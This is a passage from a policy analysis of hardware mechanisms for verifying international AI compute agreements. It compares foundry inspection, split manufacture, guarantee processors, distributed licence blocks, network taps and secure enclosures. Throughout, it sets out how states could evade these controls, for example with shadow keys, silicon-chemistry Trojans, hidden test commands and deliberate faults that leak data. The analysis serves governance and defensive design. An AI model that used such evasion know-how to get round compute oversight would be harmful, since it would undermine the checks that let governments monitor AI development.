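Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the procedures and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Secrecy would achieve little, because the member states are the most likely to cheat and would know the procedures anyway.

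Nobody has tried the scheme. Its parts have precedents in other fields, but no chip factory is known to have hosted resident inspectors from rival governments.

The inspectors would be cheap. Three blocs that each kept one inspector at six sites around the clock would need about 76 full-time staff, before holidays. The bigger problem is that the inspectors could see little. In a modern foundry, wafers move between closed machines that follow stored instructions, and a changed instruction looks the same on camera as the correct one. The machine locks address this more directly, but they work best on a line that makes a single product. An accelerator normally shares its line with other customers' chips, so the representative would have to approve frequent changes and would learn those customers' schedules.

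### Would production stop being the weakest link?

Aarne and Petrie claim that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably make production harder to attack than the finished devices. They reason that an attacker would have to get past several largely independent checks. The attacker would need to compromise factory machines unnoticed, alter particular batches, rig the draw so that those batches went to a corrupt test site, and then escape the final sampling.

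The argument depends on the checks being independent. If each of four checks misses a change 20% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, all four miss it about once in 625 attempts. But if one government can give orders to the factory, its guards and the test site, the first three checks fail together, and the chance of escaping all four is 20%. Inspectors from other blocs and randomly chosen test sites abroad are meant to prevent this, so they matter more than the cameras or the packaging. Some changes can also get past every check at once. Resident inspectors would not notice a change in the silicon's chemistry, and it would probably pass functional tests and ordinary microscope imaging as well.

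The claim is convincing for a cheat who needs only one compromised device. That cheat would probably find it easier to attack a delivered chip in a laboratory, as researchers already do with commercial processors. A government that wanted thousands of compromised chips would find it slow to open them one by one, whereas a single change on the production line would alter many chips without extra work. Random sampling should catch an alteration on that scale if the laboratory can recognise it. No one has published a detection rate for accelerators at 5 nm and below, so the claim is unproven for the chips that matter most.

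The authorised break-in attempts could provide some evidence. If 30 realistic attempts all failed, the authority could say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 10% of the time. If only ten were made and all failed, that limit would be about 26%. The teams making the attempts would need the resources of a real government, including the cooperation of insiders, or the result would be too optimistic.

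### Few companies to watch

A few companies make most of the world's made-to-order chips. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC 3.9% and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3.2%, as The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports. The ten largest together had 96.5%.

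These shares cover every kind of contract-made chip, including cheap power regulators. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher, since 79% of its third-quarter wafer revenue came from its 7 nm and finer processes, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in accelerators, comes from three companies. 박 cites Counterpoint Research's second-quarter shares of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

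Inspectors at a few companies could cover most accelerators, which makes oversight easier to organise. The same concentration puts those companies in a strong position to refuse inspection. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines were fully booked in the spring of 2026, so any inspection that slowed them would cost sales.

For China the concentration is a reason for suspicion. The leading foundry is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington arms, and the leading memory makers are in South Korea and the United States. China can't easily replace them. China's three largest foundries had about 8.5% of the contract market, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to a Taiwanese official's reading of TrendForce data reported in 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, had 7% of that market, and Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix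 in DRAM market share* (2026) quotes an analyst who says it is unclear how far CXMT will expand into high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing therefore has the most to gain from inspectors in foreign factories, and Washington would have the same interest in inspecting SMIC if an agreement covered China's own accelerators. Each government could offer access to the plants on its side in return for access to the other's. Taiwan and South Korea would also have to agree, though they are unlikely to be the main parties.

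### Trusted foundries

The US government has faced a domestic version of this problem with chips for its weapons. The Defense Department set up its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, at first around IBM's American plants. A defence agency now accredits companies for each stage, from design and mask-making to packaging and testing. According to Trippel and colleagues, in 2005 the government identified untrusted foundries as the most significant weakness in its chip supply.

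Accreditation applies to companies and their staff, and it works because the government that vets them is also the buyer. An international authority could also cover every stage, but a rival state would see the Pentagon's approval of a factory as a reason for doubt.

The programme has also struggled to keep up with chip technology. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip plants in 2015 and gave up on 7 nm production in 2018, so those plants can't make a current accelerator. Trippel and colleagues put the price of a leading-edge factory at $15 billion to $20 billion by 2020 and note that this forces even governments to buy chips from outside suppliers. Building a new plant that every party trusted would cost at least that much, and the parties would still have to trust its staff.

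### Splitting manufacture between plants

A designer can also use an untrusted foundry without showing it the whole design. In split manufacture, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and a trusted plant adds some or all of the wiring. The first foundry can't tell what each group of transistors is for, so it doesn't know where to put a hidden circuit. If the package holds several dies, the designer can instead hide connections from the foundry by putting them in the interposer.

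This helps a designer that distrusts its foundry, but it does little for an authority that suspects both, because the designer can tell the foundry what it needs to know. It also conflicts with publishing the security block's design, which gives outsiders their best chance of finding a shadow key. Tashdid and colleagues add that relying on a trusted finishing plant lowers the share of working chips and is hard to scale up.

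*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that depends less on secrecy. The interposer would contain working circuits, and a trusted domestic plant would make it on an older process, such as 65 or 90 nm. All traffic between dies would pass through the interposer, which would check each memory request against a table of permissions and block any that the table does not allow. One die could not send requests under another's identity, because the interposer would attach the sender's identity. In tests on a 64-core design, one form of this check slowed programs by about 4% on average.

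The older process is attractive for an international agreement. Many more countries, including China, have plants at 65 or 90 nm than at 5 nm, so rival governments would have more sites to choose from. Inspectors could also check the finished chips more reliably, since the Bochum team found every planted difference on its 90 and 65 nm chips.

The interposer could keep a malicious die away from the security block's memory, but Williams and colleagues leave secure boot to future work, so their design doesn't check firmware signatures. It wouldn't detect a die that accepted a shadow key and then made only permitted requests. Someone would also have to check that the packaging house used the approved interposer, by watching the assembly or opening finished packages.

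## Would a separate security chip be easier to verify than the accelerator?

A checking interposer moves part of the security work onto silicon that inspectors can examine more easily than the processor. Other proposals go further, and can usefully be compared by how much silicon someone has to check before trusting the key. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. A security block of a million gates would have about four million transistors, 1/20,000 as many.

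### A key inside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne expect that building the protection into the accelerator would give the best security. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder for an attacker to change. The same set of masks would also print the accelerator and its security hardware, so nobody could divert accelerators before the factory adds that hardware.

The disadvantage of a security block inside the accelerator is that other processors on the chip might bypass it. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each chip. Some of them run a management unit that has full access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Even after approving the security block, inspectors would have to show that these processors could not load code without the block's approval, and Nvidia keeps the processors' designs secret. Publishing the block's design,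 as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would not remove either obstacle.

### A guarantee processor beside it

Petrie and Aarne argue that outsiders could audit flexHEG's guarantee processor, which holds the approvers' keys, much more easily than a whole accelerator. The processor can be smaller and simpler, and its maker could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), add that the processor could be much slower than a leading AI chip. If so, a factory could probably make it on an older process, and inspectors can check chips made that way more reliably.

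The processor's minimum size depends on its job. Storing keys and checking signatures takes little circuitry. Encrypting everything that enters or leaves the accelerator takes far more, at roughly 75 operations per byte by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes a second that an H100 exchanges with its server would therefore take computing capacity equal to about 0.5% of the H100's. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes a second on its links to other accelerators would take about 3%, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Petrie and Aarne would also like the processor to check some of the accelerator's calculations by repeating them. Keeping up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's power.

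A processor that did all of this would be a fast, modern chip, and inspectors would lose much of the advantage. An agreement would do better to put the keys and signature checks in a small open chip, and the heavy work in a separate part that the chip controls.

Petrie and Aarne also consider an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. Its regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot, and anyone could audit the published settings. Loading several settings that do the same job would also make it hard for a foundry to plant a Trojan in the right place. But inspectors would have to find out which keys authorise changes to the settings.

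### One processor from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if two blocs can't agree on a trustworthy processor, each supply its own, built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

Suppose bloc A puts a hidden key in its processor and uses it to sign a rule change that bloc B never approved. A's processor accepts the change and B's rejects it, so their outputs differ and the device locks. To succeed, A would need a hidden key in both processors. So neither bloc has to prove that the other's processor has no hidden key. Countries outside both blocs can rely on this arrangement as long as they don't expect the two to collude.

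Both blocs still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs, but it can be tiny. Comparing two 256-bit results takes 256 gates to find bits that differ and 255 to combine the answers, or 511 in all. Each processor would sign with its own key, so the circuit would have to compare their decisions, not their signatures. Aarne and Petrie note that the comparison needs an enclosure both blocs trust, and suggest nesting several, each made by a different bloc.

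In Petrie and Aarne's example, duplicating the security processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The political problem seems more serious, because either bloc could disable every device by making its own processor disagree with the other. Petrie and Aarne suggest a majority vote among three processors from different manufacturers. Two rival blocs would then have to agree on who makes the third, and that manufacturer could side with one bloc against the other.

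### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the opposite approach and spreads thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. They control whether the chip may be used, not which firmware it loads, so a shadow key here would be one that issues valid licences. Each block works independently:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
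2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops an essential function that it controls, such as addition or the routing of data.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Someone attacking a finished chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

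The repetition makes one part of the key check easier. If even one block held a lookalike key, it would reject the authority's licences and the chip would start giving wrong results. So a chip that works properly on the authority's licences alone must hold the right key in nearly all its working blocks.

A block might also accept a second key. A cheater would need that key in most of the blocks to unlock the chip, so inspectors could examine a random sample. If half the blocks accepted the key, a sample of ten would miss it about once in 1,024 tries. Ten blocks contain about 90,000 gates, which would take a little over two hours to image at the rate the Bochum team achieved on its 28 nm chip, though nobody has published such a test at 5 nm. Imaging all 10,000 blocks at that rate would take one microscope three months.

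A foundry would therefore have to make the same change in thousands of copies of the block, whereas a dishonest designer could change them all by editing the source code once. Reviewers would have only about 9,000 gates to read, but Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block in case one has a flaw, and they would have to review each kind.

Some of the alternatives are harder to check for shadow keys, because anyone who copied a block's secrets at the factory could issue licences for it. One stores a secret key in antifuses. Another uses no cryptography, and instead the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits. Each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and have to guess the other 25 in a new request. At one guess a second, trying all the combinations would take about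 a year.

Inspectors would also have to review more of the design than the blocks themselves. Petrie wants auditors to check the layout for any path that avoids the blocks, and such a path could be anywhere on the chip. Inspectors would need to check the test circuits too, because these often reach memory elements all over a chip. A hidden test command that filled every allowance at once would unlock the chip without a key.

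Petrie warns that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, and that owners might worry about the random numbers leaving the building. Stolen data can be disguised as random numbers. He estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of them each time it renewed its licence, so 100,000 chips would send about a gigabyte. He also advises using different authorisation keys for different batches, which fits poorly with keys fixed in the circuits because each new key would need a new mask.

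### Devices outside the chip

A fourth approach leaves the accelerator unchanged and monitors it from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Analysts then compare this data with what the operator claims to have run.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, sets out how taps could work between two governments that don't trust each other's chips:

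1. A tap on the link between a group of servers and the outside world hashes all the traffic and sends out only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data.
2. An optical splitter gives both sides the same hashes, so the operator can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds the data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Each government has a computer there, which repeats the calculation and checks it against the recorded output.
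5. A result leaves the room only if both computers agree.

As in the two-processor design, each side relies on its own chips and compares the results. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as the splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

Under this scheme the accelerator doesn't need the authority's key, and a shadow key in its firmware matters much less. Someone holding the shadow key could run unapproved work, but any results that left through the tap would have to match a calculation the operator had declared. The scheme can detect violations but can't stop a chip from running. It also fails if data can leave by another route, so Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling. A dishonest device could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer,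 so he would have the two sides agree on a limit for such faults.

### The dispute over on-chip security

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that security features built into AI chips give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But it lists "severe security challenges" for these features, such as untrusted suppliers, and warns that insecure chips may need to be replaced. A firmware update can't correct a fault in the boot ROM or the circuits. If the flaw is in an external device, the operator can replace it and keep the accelerator.

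Aarne and Petrie would answer the supplier problem with their layers of factory oversight. That answer works better for a guarantee processor than for an accelerator, because a small chip could have its own production line, with machines locked to one design. The two positions are also closer than they look, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts flexHEG as an external device and predicts that cheaters could get around both built-in and external devices until much more research is done.

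Cankaya disagrees more fundamentally. He would treat any foreign-made chip as untrusted even after inspection, and wants researchers to stop pursuing processors that two rival states could both trust. He points to Trojans that alter only the chemistry of the silicon. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

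The nuclear experience is a good reason to keep the shared part very small. A comparison circuit of about 500 gates might qualify as extremely simple, while a general-purpose processor that loads updates and runs changing rules probably would not. The two-processor design therefore looks more promising than a single guarantee processor that everyone must trust.

### The bond and the enclosure

Verifying a separate security chip achieves little if the accelerator can run without it. The H100 already has a similar device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) quotes an Nvidia document about a separate device that checks the accelerator's firmware before letting it boot. If an accelerator relied on such a device alone, an attacker could leave the device intact and forge its permission to boot.

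Petrie and Aarne propose making the guarantee processor the only route by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. Inspectors could then verify the system without inspecting the accelerator's internals, because a shadow key inside it would not get its holder past the guarantee processor. They would still have to confirm that the accelerator had no other connection, and be wary of any readings the guarantee processor took from the accelerator's memory, since an attacker might falsify them in transit.

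Equipment added after manufacture is easier to detach, so its security depends more on the enclosure. If someone breaks in, the enclosure could wipe the device's secret keys or destroy the accelerator with a surge of stored electricity. It could also erase the key that decrypts firmware the accelerator needs, but Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every device.

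An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an enclosure must let this heat escape without weakening its security. Designers could put a very thin barrier between the chip and its cooler. They could also enclose both and let air or liquid pass through the wall, but each opening would be a possible way in for an attacker.

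In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Researchers had broken an older device from IBM, one of the makers. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't say at what cost per device.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep a register of devices and inspect a random sample of them where they are installed. Each device could also log when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain the gaps. A separate chip reduces the work of checking silicon, but inspectors have to keep checking the enclosures for as long as the devices are in use.

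### How long each would take

| Option | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taps built from existing parts | Weeks or months (a target) | Cankaya |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with the security built in | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips replacing older ones in frontier AI development | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

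Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Elsewhere in the report they give two to five years for the main flexHEG design, so the estimate of one to three years may apply only to a simpler version. For a version that only reports a chip's location, they allow one to two years for development and another for production and fitting.

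Petrie and Aarne's longer figure is the sum of the one to four years needed to change all the leading chip designs and the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation takes to displace the old one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects that states could verify rules on AI data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Its scheme combines special-purpose devices in each data centre with a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

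The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. This tests one way of monitoring a chip, but it doesn't test the signature checks, the bond to the accelerator or the enclosure, which matter most for a root key. Given how long OpenTitan took, the lower estimates for a processor that two rival governments would both accept look optimistic.
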